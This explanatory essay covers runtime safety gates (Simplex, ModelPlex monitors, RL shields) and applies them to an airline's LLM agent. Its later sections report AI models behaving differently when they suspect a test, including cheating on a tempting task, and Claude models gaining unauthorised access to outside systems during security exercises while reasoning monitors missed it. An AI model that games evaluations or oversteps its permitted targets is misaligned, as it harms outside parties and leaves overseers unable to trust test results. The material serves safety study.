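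Nonlinear systems are much harder. One approach divides the state space into cells and works out which cells the system can reach. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of regions to explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. With ten divisions per variable, the cart, which has two variables, has 100 cells, and an aircraft model with 16 variables has 10<sup>16</sup>. Approximation errors also accumulate over time, which is a particular problem because recoverability has no time limit.

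Yang and colleagues instead look for a barrier certificate, a function *B* that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or less in every starting state, and never increases while the baseline is in control. If *B* starts at or below zero, the system can never become unsafe under the baseline. For the cart, $B = v^2/10 - d$ works. It is positive if the cart is still moving when it reaches the wall, and it stays constant under braking because its rate of change is $-v + v = 0$.

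Computers can search for barriers in less obvious cases. For a car approaching a stop sign, Yang and colleagues' search took 1.5 seconds. A separate program checked the result in 0.3 seconds, because the search software sometimes returns false solutions. The sign stood at position 11.3, but the search found a barrier only after they moved it 1.3 units closer to the car. The general problem doesn't scale well. *Safe Controller Synthesis* (*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, 2026) describes finding a suitable barrier as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in every case. Yang and colleagues give a ten-variable system as an example of a large one.

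### Checking the fallback's plan instead of the fallback

Many of the best controllers, including neural networks, are hard to prove correct, so engineers may have no baseline they can verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline in advance. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline extends it into a full plan that should leave the system safe. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe throughout, and would continue to if its last command were repeated forever, the decision module stores the plan and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it discards the plan and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

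Suppose the cart is 11.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the advanced controller proposes to hold its speed. The baseline adds "then brake until stationary". This plan stops the cart after 11 m, so the decision module accepts it. At the next decision, with the wall 10.2 m away, the advanced controller proposes to accelerate. Any plan that begins this way needs 11.41 m to stop, so the decision module rejects it and carries out the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake.

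The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan, the decision module replaces that plan only with another safe one, and the system always carries out the stored plan. This holds whatever either controller proposes, even if a check takes too long to finish. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a transparency result, but this one requires the advanced controller to always propose commands from which recovery is possible, the baseline to find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module to accept every safe plan. A poor baseline can therefore cause many false blocks, though it can't cause a collision.

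Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in two simulation studies. In the first, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected ten plans, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units to one another, where the required minimum was 1.7. In the second, F-16 aircraft flew towards one another. The baseline controller used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system that analysts had mostly studied with two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet, so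 it interfered less with their intended routes.

The hardest case had fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, far beyond what a barrier search could handle. The networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The limit was 1,500 feet, and a half-foot margin is enough only if real aircraft respond as the simulated ones do. The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so if one laptop simulated all fifteen in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, and would often have to fall back on stored plans.

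Black-Box Simplex changes what engineers must prove before release. In the original design, they prove that the baseline works from every state in *R*. In the black-box version, they prove that the checker accepts only safe plans. Evidence about any particular plan comes at runtime and covers only the current state. Both versions need an accurate model of the system.

### What aviation certifies

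Aircraft makers already combined trusted and less trusted controllers. Sha describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller could handle. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16s in 2014, treats the pilot as the unverified controller. It compares the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre (roll upright and pull up) with a map of the terrain, and flies the manoeuvre itself if waiting longer would leave too little room.

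The standards body ASTM published the pattern as standard practice F3269, calling it run-time assurance. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), helps applicants show an aviation authority that a run-time assurance architecture keeps a drone's flight acceptably safe. The next edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops "Unmanned" from its title and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. Vukas, Torens and Wilber, who work at the US Federal Aviation Administration, the German Aerospace Center and Boeing, describe it as a way to certify functions that traditional methods may be unable to certify. The standard is good evidence that regulators and manufacturers take the argument seriously, but it doesn't show how often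 run-time assurance has prevented an accident.

The standard requires run-time assurance components to meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment sets for them. In a Simplex system, these components are the decision module, the baseline, and the sensors and software they depend on. Sha lists three things to verify: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. To keep programming faults from spreading, the 1995 design normally ran each module in its own area of memory. If a module had a safety unit, a new program communicated with the rest of the system only through that unit, so the unit could hold the program in a safe state.

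The advanced controller remains uncertified. Engineers still test it to find out whether it is useful, because a drone that switches to its baseline every minute may be safe but can't deliver parcels. The rule for switching to the baseline must match what was proved about the baseline, but the tests of the advanced controller don't need to use the same criterion as the runtime gate. If engineers prove that the baseline can stop the cart from 10 m and then set the switch at 9 m, the proof doesn't guarantee that the cart will stop in time, however much they test the advanced controller.

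### Premises that an LLM agent breaks

LLMs are the kind of component that Simplex was meant to contain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use LLMs and similar models, because verifying such large models directly runs into severe problems of scale and specification. Unlike those vehicles and robots, the airline's agent has no position, speed or brakes, and the proof depends on these in three places.

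The decision module must be able to measure the state. Sha and colleagues assume it can, and this is partly true for the airline, since software can read the fare, the time of purchase and whether the seat is still free. But no sensor can detect whether the person typing is the account holder or whether she understood what she was agreeing to. Even for robots, Zheng and colleagues warn that the link between what sensors detect and the concepts in a safety rule is often incomplete, and they want components to report "unknown" instead of guessing. A cautious gate would have to treat "unknown" as unrecoverable, and this would happen constantly with an agent that deals with people.

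The dynamics must also be known. Physics limits what a cart can do in the next tenth of a second, and a database write is perhaps even more predictable. But the effects of an email depend on who reads it and what they do next. Foo notes that in some industries, such as chemical processing, engineers have no precise model and may have to find the recoverable region by experiment. The airline could similarly test which cancellations its staff manage to reverse, but a sample would give an estimate rather than a proof.

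Finally, the system must not be able to move far between decisions. The cart covers at most 1.01 m, and the whole calculation depends on that limit. One tool call by an LLM agent can cancel a booking, or run a script that cancels ten thousand. Checking more often doesn't help if a single call does all the damage. For systems that move in discrete steps, Sha and colleagues suggest measuring the smallest number of hazardous intermediate states between normal operation and harm. That number is zero when `cancel_booking` releases the seat immediately.

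Unlike the laws of motion, though, this is something the airline can change. It can limit each call to one booking and hold a cancelled seat for ten minutes before anyone else can buy it. Then the worst that can happen before the next check is one cancelled booking with the seat still available, and the airline can ask, as for the cart, whether there is enough time left to recover. It would still need a fallback that can restore the booking within those ten minutes.

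## What did the certificate take for granted, and can that be checked at runtime?

The cart's switching rule prevents a collision only if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the cart accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and the decision module acts every 0.1 s. Every certificate has this conditional form. If *A* stands for the assumptions and *G* for the guarantee, what the engineers establish before release is

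$$A \Rightarrow G,$$

and *G* by itself remains unproven until somebody confirms *A*.

Suppose rain cuts the braking to 3 m/s². A cart moving at 10 m/s can travel 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s before the next decision, and it then needs $10.2^2/(2 \times 3) \approx 17.34$ m to stop. The gate should now hand over 18.35 m from the wall instead of 11.41 m. But it still uses the old figure, so when the wall is 11.5 m away, it lets the advanced controller accelerate. At the next decision it hands over to the baseline, which brakes as hard as it can, and the cart hits the wall at about 6.4 m/s.

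The gate applied the certified rule correctly to accurate readings of speed and distance, so a second computer running the same rule would have made the same decision. A check on the brakes could have revealed the problem, so the most useful runtime check may test *A* instead of repeating *G*. However, *G* can hold even when *A* fails. A cart on a wet track 40 m from the wall is in no danger, but a gate that stops it as soon as the track is wet will block a lot of harmless driving.

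### Deriving the check from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, show how to derive a check on the assumptions from the safety proof itself. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most *m* litres and currently holds *x*. A controller sets the flow *f*, which is negative when the tank drains, and acts at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the controller may choose any flow from −1 to $(m-x)/\varepsilon$ litres per second, so the tank cannot overfill before the next decision. The safety theorem is

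$$\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,\psi.$$

Here α is one round of the model, in which the controller chooses a flow and the water level then changes at that rate. The star means any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the level starts between 0 and *m* (φ), it is always between 0 and *m* afterwards (ψ).

A monitor that checked ψ would be useless for prevention, since it would raise the alarm once the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead compare two consecutive readings and ask whether the model could have gone from one to the other. If *x* stands for the values in the earlier reading and $x^+$ for those in the later one, the condition is

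$$\langle\alpha^*\rangle\,(x = x^+).$$

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run", so the condition holds if some run of the model matches what the sensors recorded.

No program could evaluate this formula quickly as it stands, because α contains free choices and a differential equation. A theorem prover therefore does the hard work in advance. It simplifies the question to a single round and tries to prove that every pair of readings fits the model. This attempt has to fail, since some pairs don't fit, but it leaves behind the arithmetic conditions that the prover could not establish. Those conditions are the monitor. For the tank, with $t^+$ as the time since the last decision, they are

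$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \quad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \quad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon, \quad x \ge 0, \quad x^+ \ge 0.$$

A 100-litre tank holds 95 litres, and its controller chooses an inflow every ten seconds. Choosing 0.8 litres per second would break the first condition, which allows at most 0.5. If the controller chooses 0.2, the tank should hold 97 litres ten seconds later. A reading of 98, perhaps caused by a stuck valve, would break the second condition. The tank would not have overflowed, and a monitor for ψ would have reported no violation, but the water would no longer be behaving as assumed in the proof.

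Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the first reading satisfies φ and every consecutive pair of readings passes the monitor, then the current reading satisfies ψ. Each pair that passes is a step the model allows, so the whole sequence is a run the model allows, and the safety theorem covers every such run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on a safety model for self-driving cars, describes the current state as inheriting the safety proof. As with Simplex, the controller can be any software. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors differ from a Simplex monitor because they come with a proof of their own correctness and also check the physics. The cart's decision module checks only whether the controls are safe, so it can't detect the rain.

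### Finding out in time

A pair of readings can show only that the system has already departed from the model. When the cart brakes from 10.2 m/s, it should slow to 9.7 m/s in 0.1 s, but on the wet track it slows only to 9.9 m/s. A ModelPlex monitor would detect this at the next decision. By then the wall would be about 9.5 m away, but the cart would need 16.3 m to stop.

Mitsch and Platzer add two monitors that act earlier. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the machinery and replaces any that the verified model does not allow. A prediction monitor checks whether the next state could be unsafe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. For the cart, engineers could specify braking of anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², and the handover would then always come at 18.35 m. This is safe in the rain, but on dry days the advanced controller loses control about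 7 m earlier than necessary. If the deviation has no limit, the monitor cannot guarantee that future states will be safe.

The engineers could also have the cart tap its brakes for 0.1 s while the wall is still 30 m away. Its speed would fall from 10 to 9.5 m/s on a dry track but only to 9.7 m/s on a wet one, so they could tell whether the track is wet while there is still plenty of room to change the threshold. An airline that relies on restoring cancelled bookings could cancel and restore a dummy booking every morning to check that restoring works.

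Engineers also have to decide how closely reality must match the model. Sensor noise would make a check against an exact equation for the water level fail constantly, and the fallback would take over needlessly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbances in the model and derive the monitor from the resulting model. This gives fewer false alarms, but the controller must then choose lower inflows to leave a margin for these errors.

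The options after an alarm depend on whether anything irreversible has happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a fallback can recover from a bad control decision if the system can still discard or instantly undo it, as with a command that has not yet reached the machinery. The airline's gate can still discard a decision to cancel until `cancel_booking` runs.

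### Writing the assumptions down

Makers of automated cars list many of their assumptions in an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. It might specify mapped city streets, speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight and dry weather. The car can check these conditions with its map, speedometer, clock and rain sensor, without having to assess whether it is driving well. If conditions move outside the domain, the car prompts a person to take over or stops safely.

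The airline could write a similar list for its agent, covering the languages, booking types and conversation lengths that the testers tried. Software could check every item before or during a conversation. But the list would contain only conditions that somebody thought of. A customer could write in English about an ordinary booking, finish in ten turns, and still ask for something unlike anything in the test suite.

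Zheng and colleagues include operational design domains among the assumptions in a component's contract, along with sensor quality and response times. A contract of this kind states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Phan and colleagues use the following rule to combine two components, where $\langle p\rangle\,M\,\langle q\rangle$ means that component *M* guarantees *q* if *p* holds:

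$$\frac{\langle p\rangle\,M_1\,\langle q\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\,M_2\,\langle p\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\,(M_1 \parallel M_2)\,\langle q\rangle}$$

If $M_1$ guarantees *q* whenever *p* holds, and $M_2$ guarantees *p* unconditionally, then together they guarantee *q* unconditionally. Suppose $M_1$ is the airline's gate and $M_2$ is the booking database. Here *q* means that no ineligible cancellations occur, and *p* means that the database returns the correct fare and time of purchase. The gate's guarantee depends on *p*, so whoever certifies the database has to establish *p*, or the airline has no guarantee about cancellations.

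The word "true" in the second premise means that one component must provide its guarantee unconditionally. Suppose the gate's developers rely on the payment system to reject duplicate refunds, while the payment system's developers rely on the gate to do so. Both components honour their contracts, and the customer gets two refunds. The rule supports no conclusion in this case, because neither component's guarantee is unconditional.

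### What an agent's test results assume

Many of the assumptions behind an agent's certificate are about things that have no contract, such as customers. In the test suite, a language model or a script usually plays the customer, and the tools are often imitations that change a practice database. The airline's test results support conclusions about live service only if several assumptions hold, and some are much easier to check than others.

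| Assumption | Is there a runtime check? | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the same permissions as in testing | Yes. Compare its credentials and tool list with the tested version before each session | Extra access that a tool gains through another system |
| Live tools behave like the test versions | Partly. Compare the records before and after each write | Effects outside those records |
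| Real customers resemble the simulated ones | Only over many conversations. Compare their topics, languages and lengths with the test suite | Unusual requests that look ordinary by these measures |
| The model acts the same when it suspects a test | Not for a single action. Compare its error rates in testing and in production | Errors that nobody recognises in production |

The check on tools applies the idea behind ModelPlex to software. The test version of `cancel_booking` is a model in which one booking changes from active to cancelled. If the live version also cancels the return flight, the records before and after the call don't fit that model. The airline would discover this only after the first bad cancellation, but it could stop the agent before the next one.

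### Does the model act the same when it suspects a test?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says safety benchmarks make a "silent assumption" that behaviour in tests is a reliable guide to behaviour in deployment. This assumption is unsafe because models can often recognise tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each to find out whether they would classify it as a test. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

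Models may also distinguish tests from deployment without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only a model's internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts for all six models studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

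Recognising a test matters to the certificate only if the model then acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap (a difference in how often they go along with requests in the two settings) of more than 1%. More recent results for agents are less reassuring. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between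 evaluation and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change in the direction that testers usually fear. The experiment gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line, which described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate went only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The result may be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

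Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading internal activations examined transcripts of safety audits, and a judge model scored them. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% of those for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

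An airline can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed margin from its test results, because Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest the certificate would be too pessimistic, while peralice's suggest it would be too optimistic. The airline could instead start with a small number of real customers, have staff review the agent's decisions, and compare the error rate with the one from testing. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluation and production directly.

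### When the test itself rests on a false assumption

A model may also mistake the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that released versions have, so the safety of everyone outside the exercise depended largely on the assumption that the models could not reach the internet.

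Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to its surroundings as simulated. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed part of the transcript with stronger signs that the system was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model said the system was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the target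 was a live machine on the public internet.

A runtime check on the assumption would have been simple, because software can test whether an outside connection works. But the check should not rely on the agent's description of its surroundings. When Anthropic ran new monitors over the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on its conclusion that nothing was real. Monitors designed to block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour.

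Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says testers should now confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. In Anthropic's own evaluations, a classifier checks for unexpected internet access, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the seal fails, whereas the statement becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that what it encounters is real. But an instruction can't replace the seal. When researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

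Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have stopped if the systems had been real.

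## What does shielding show about training and testing an agent behind its gate?

The Claude models in Anthropic's security exercises ran without the safeguards that released versions have. Certifying an agent from tests without its gate means assuming that the agent will do as well once the gate starts refusing or replacing its actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tested this assumption directly, because they can train the same small agent many times, with and without a gate. Some of their gates are shields, which engineers compute from a specification and a model of the environment.

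### Computing the permitted actions

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a running system to enforce safety properties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to agents that learn. One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. Nobody knows in advance which water levels keep the heating bill low, so the agent has to learn them.

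The engineers first write the requirement in temporal logic. The rule for a valve that has just closed is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big),$$

where **G** means "at every moment" and each **X** means "one second later". Software translates the whole requirement into an automaton, which for the valve rules only has to track the current setting and how long it has lasted. A second automaton describes the environment. In any second, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open, and fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed. This abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about heating.

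Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states. Each second, the agent chooses a valve setting and the environment chooses how the level changes. The agent loses if it ever breaks the requirement. The winning region *W* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. A program finds it by starting with the set $W_0$ of states that do not yet break the requirement, and repeatedly removing those from which every action might lead outside the set:

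$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{some action leads from } g \text{ only to states in } W_i \,\}.$$

When nothing more drops out, what remains is *W*. The shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes are in *W*.

Suppose the valve is open, must stay open for one more second, and the level is 98 litres. The tank could reach 100 litres, so this state is removed from *W*. The state with 96 litres and two more seconds to wait is also removed, because it could lead to the 98-litre state. If the valve is closed at 94 litres, opening it could lead to the 96-litre state, so the shield forbids opening it. The 94-litre state stays in *W* because the agent can leave the valve closed.

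In general, opening the valve commits the agent to a rise of up to 6 litres, so the shield permits it only up to 93 litres. Closing it commits the agent to a fall of up to 3 litres, so the shield permits that only from 4 litres. In whole litres, the complete list for a valve that is free to switch is:

| Valve now | Level | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open |
| Closed | 2–93 | Open, or leave closed |
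| Closed | 94–99 | Leave closed |
| Open | 1–3 | Leave open |
| Open | 4–97 | Close, or leave open |
| Open | 98–99 | Close |

The winning region resembles the recoverable set in Simplex, but it includes every state from which some strategy can keep the system safe, not only those from which one particular baseline controller can. A shield can therefore leave the agent more freedom than a Simplex switch built around a mediocre baseline.

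Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield forbids an action only if, after it, some environment that fits the abstraction and the observations so far could cause a violation whatever the agent did next. This guarantee is weaker than transparency. For example, the shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres, although this is usually harmless. The tank overflows only if the inflow stays at its maximum for three seconds while nobody uses any water. With a better model that capped the inflow at 1.5 litres per second, the shield would permit opening the valve. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the proof no longer applies and the tank may overflow.

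### Filtering the choices or correcting the pick

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first, then substitutes a permitted action if the choice is unsafe. For the airline, removing `cancel_booking` from the tool list until the customer has logged in would be preemptive, while intercepting the call would be post-posed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides post-posed methods into those that substitute any safe action and those that find the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Finding the closest action makes sense for the thrust of a rotor, but cancelling a ticket has no obvious closest safe action.

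A correcting shield works even on an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn from a correction. Suppose the tank's agent asks to open the valve at 99 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the heating bill is low. If the agent receives the ordinary reward, it may learn that asking to open the valve at 99 litres is fine, which is true behind the shield because the request has no effect. The designer can instead penalise requests that the shield corrects, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the final agent will stop making them. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training whichever reward the designer chooses.

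### Bounding the risk when certainty is impossible

Sometimes no action is completely safe, as for a car in traffic. Engineers can then use a model with probabilities and permit an action only if its risk is low enough. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action *a* in state *s*. A probabilistic shield permits *a* if

$$r(s,a) \le \lambda.$$

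Suppose the tank's inflow each second is equally likely to be 1 or 2 litres, and its outflow 0 or 1, all independently. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank overflows only if all six inflows and outflows are unfavourable, which has a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. At 95 litres, it overflows if at least five of the six are unfavourable, which has a probability of 7/64, or 11%. A shield with λ = 0.05 would therefore permit opening the valve at 94 litres but not at 95.

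*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents trained to play a game behind such shields, with λ set to 0.01 or 0.5. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Telling the agent which actions were unsafe also helped.

λ limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. If an agent makes 20 decisions in a conversation, each with a separate 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. An airline that wants forbidden writes in fewer than 1% of conversations would therefore need a much lower λ for each call, or a shield that tracks how much risk the conversation has already used up.

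### Adding the gate late, or taking it away

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) give the clearest comparison in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained controllers for a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. At each of 250 steps, the drone scored up to one point for staying close to the path. Their gate was a safety filter that used a model of the drone to predict whether a command would break limits on position, speed and tilt. If so, the filter made the smallest change to the command that kept the drone within them. They trained some controllers behind the filter and others without it, then tested each one with and without it.

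| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, ten times that penalty | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The agent in the first row gets its gate only at deployment and loses about 10% of its score. One likely cause is what Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call chattering, in which the controller keeps issuing commands that would cross a limit and the filter keeps blocking them, so the drone flies jerkily. The agent in the third row trained behind the gate and then lost it. It did best of all with the filter but very badly without it.

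If an evaluator had tested these controllers only without the filter, the one in the third row would have ranked last by a wide margin, although it is the best one to deploy behind the filter. Scores without the filter also do not show violations. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone could follow the path perfectly only by breaking the limits. All the controllers broke limits with the filter off, and none did with it on. This was true even of the controller in the last row, whose average score did not change.

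The benefit of training behind the filter is smaller than the first and third rows suggest. A controller trained without the filter but penalized for breaking limits scored 210.3, less than 2% below the best, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 14. Results were similar in five flights with a real drone. Out of a possible 375 points, the controller trained behind the filter averaged 316.1, the one trained with a penalty alone 311.7, and the one trained with neither 263.5. The filtered controllers were also the only ones to begin every practice flight in a state from which the filter could keep them safe, and in simulation this change improved scores by itself.

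Unequal starting conditions are a known problem in this field. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some had given only the safe agents an easier range of starting points, or had tuned only the safe methods. When they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They then trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested them with and without the gate.

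In one task, a spacecraft had to dock slowly with another, and the gate enforced a speed limit that fell as the two came closer. For one learning algorithm and one type of gate, the shares of successful dockings were:

| Task | Penalty when the gate intervenes? | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
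| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Removing the gate made no difference on a simpler task, balancing a pendulum. Even within the two-dimensional docking task, some agents came to depend on the gate and others did not, although only the random seed differed. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the training method whether an agent depends on its gate, and has to test the agent without it.

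### Should an agent train behind its gate?

The case for training an agent behind its gate is that it learns in the system where it will work. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield and the environment together form an ordinary learning problem, so algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, provided the agent can observe the shield's state. In their tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. A simulated car trained without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches.

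Rewards and penalties may not fully replace the gate. When the gate was absent from training in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent visited a much wider range of states and earned substantially less, and a reward designed to encourage stability did not make up for this. Training behind a gate is also safer, which matters if it happens on real equipment. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a drone trained without a gate broke a limit in 83% of its training steps, compared with 0.2% for a drone trained with one.

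Hamilton and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. In their study, the agents that most consistently did best trained without a gate and received a penalty for each violation. But Hamilton and colleagues ranked training methods by how well the agents performed without the gate, whereas Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues were interested in performance with it. This difference explains much of the disagreement. If the gate will always be there, only performance with it matters, and an agent's dependence on it does no harm. Performance without it matters if the gate might fail or be replaced with a different one.

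Suppose an airline's agent had learned to call `cancel_booking` for every customer who asks, leaving the gate to refuse the ineligible ones. While the gate worked, no forbidden cancellation would go through. If a faulty update then made the gate approve everything, the agent would cancel any ticket on request. Testers would have had a warning if they had counted blocked attempts as well as completed cancellations.

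Designers can make an agent less dependent on its gate. In the drone experiment and in both docking tasks, agents coped better without the gate if training had penalized each intervention heavily enough. Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of learning from corrections across five algorithms, and found that such a penalty also gave the best performance and the fewest interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) suggests phasing the shield out gradually, so that the agent learns to imitate it. This suggestion is for shields that are stricter than necessary, where an occasional violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. The gate has to stay where violations are dangerous, because even the drone that kept its full score without the gate broke limits.

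The airline probably did not train its LLM, so its agent is like the drone whose filter was added only at deployment. The tests that support the certificate should therefore include the production gate. Tests without the gate measure how much harm the agent would do if the gate failed, and the airline should report those results separately.

### What an LLM agent has instead of a model

A shield can use a rough model, as long as the model covers everything the environment might do. Carr and colleagues proved that, if the requirement is only to avoid certain states, the model does not need probabilities but must include every possible transition. Extra transitions can make the shield stricter, but a missing one can invalidate the guarantee.

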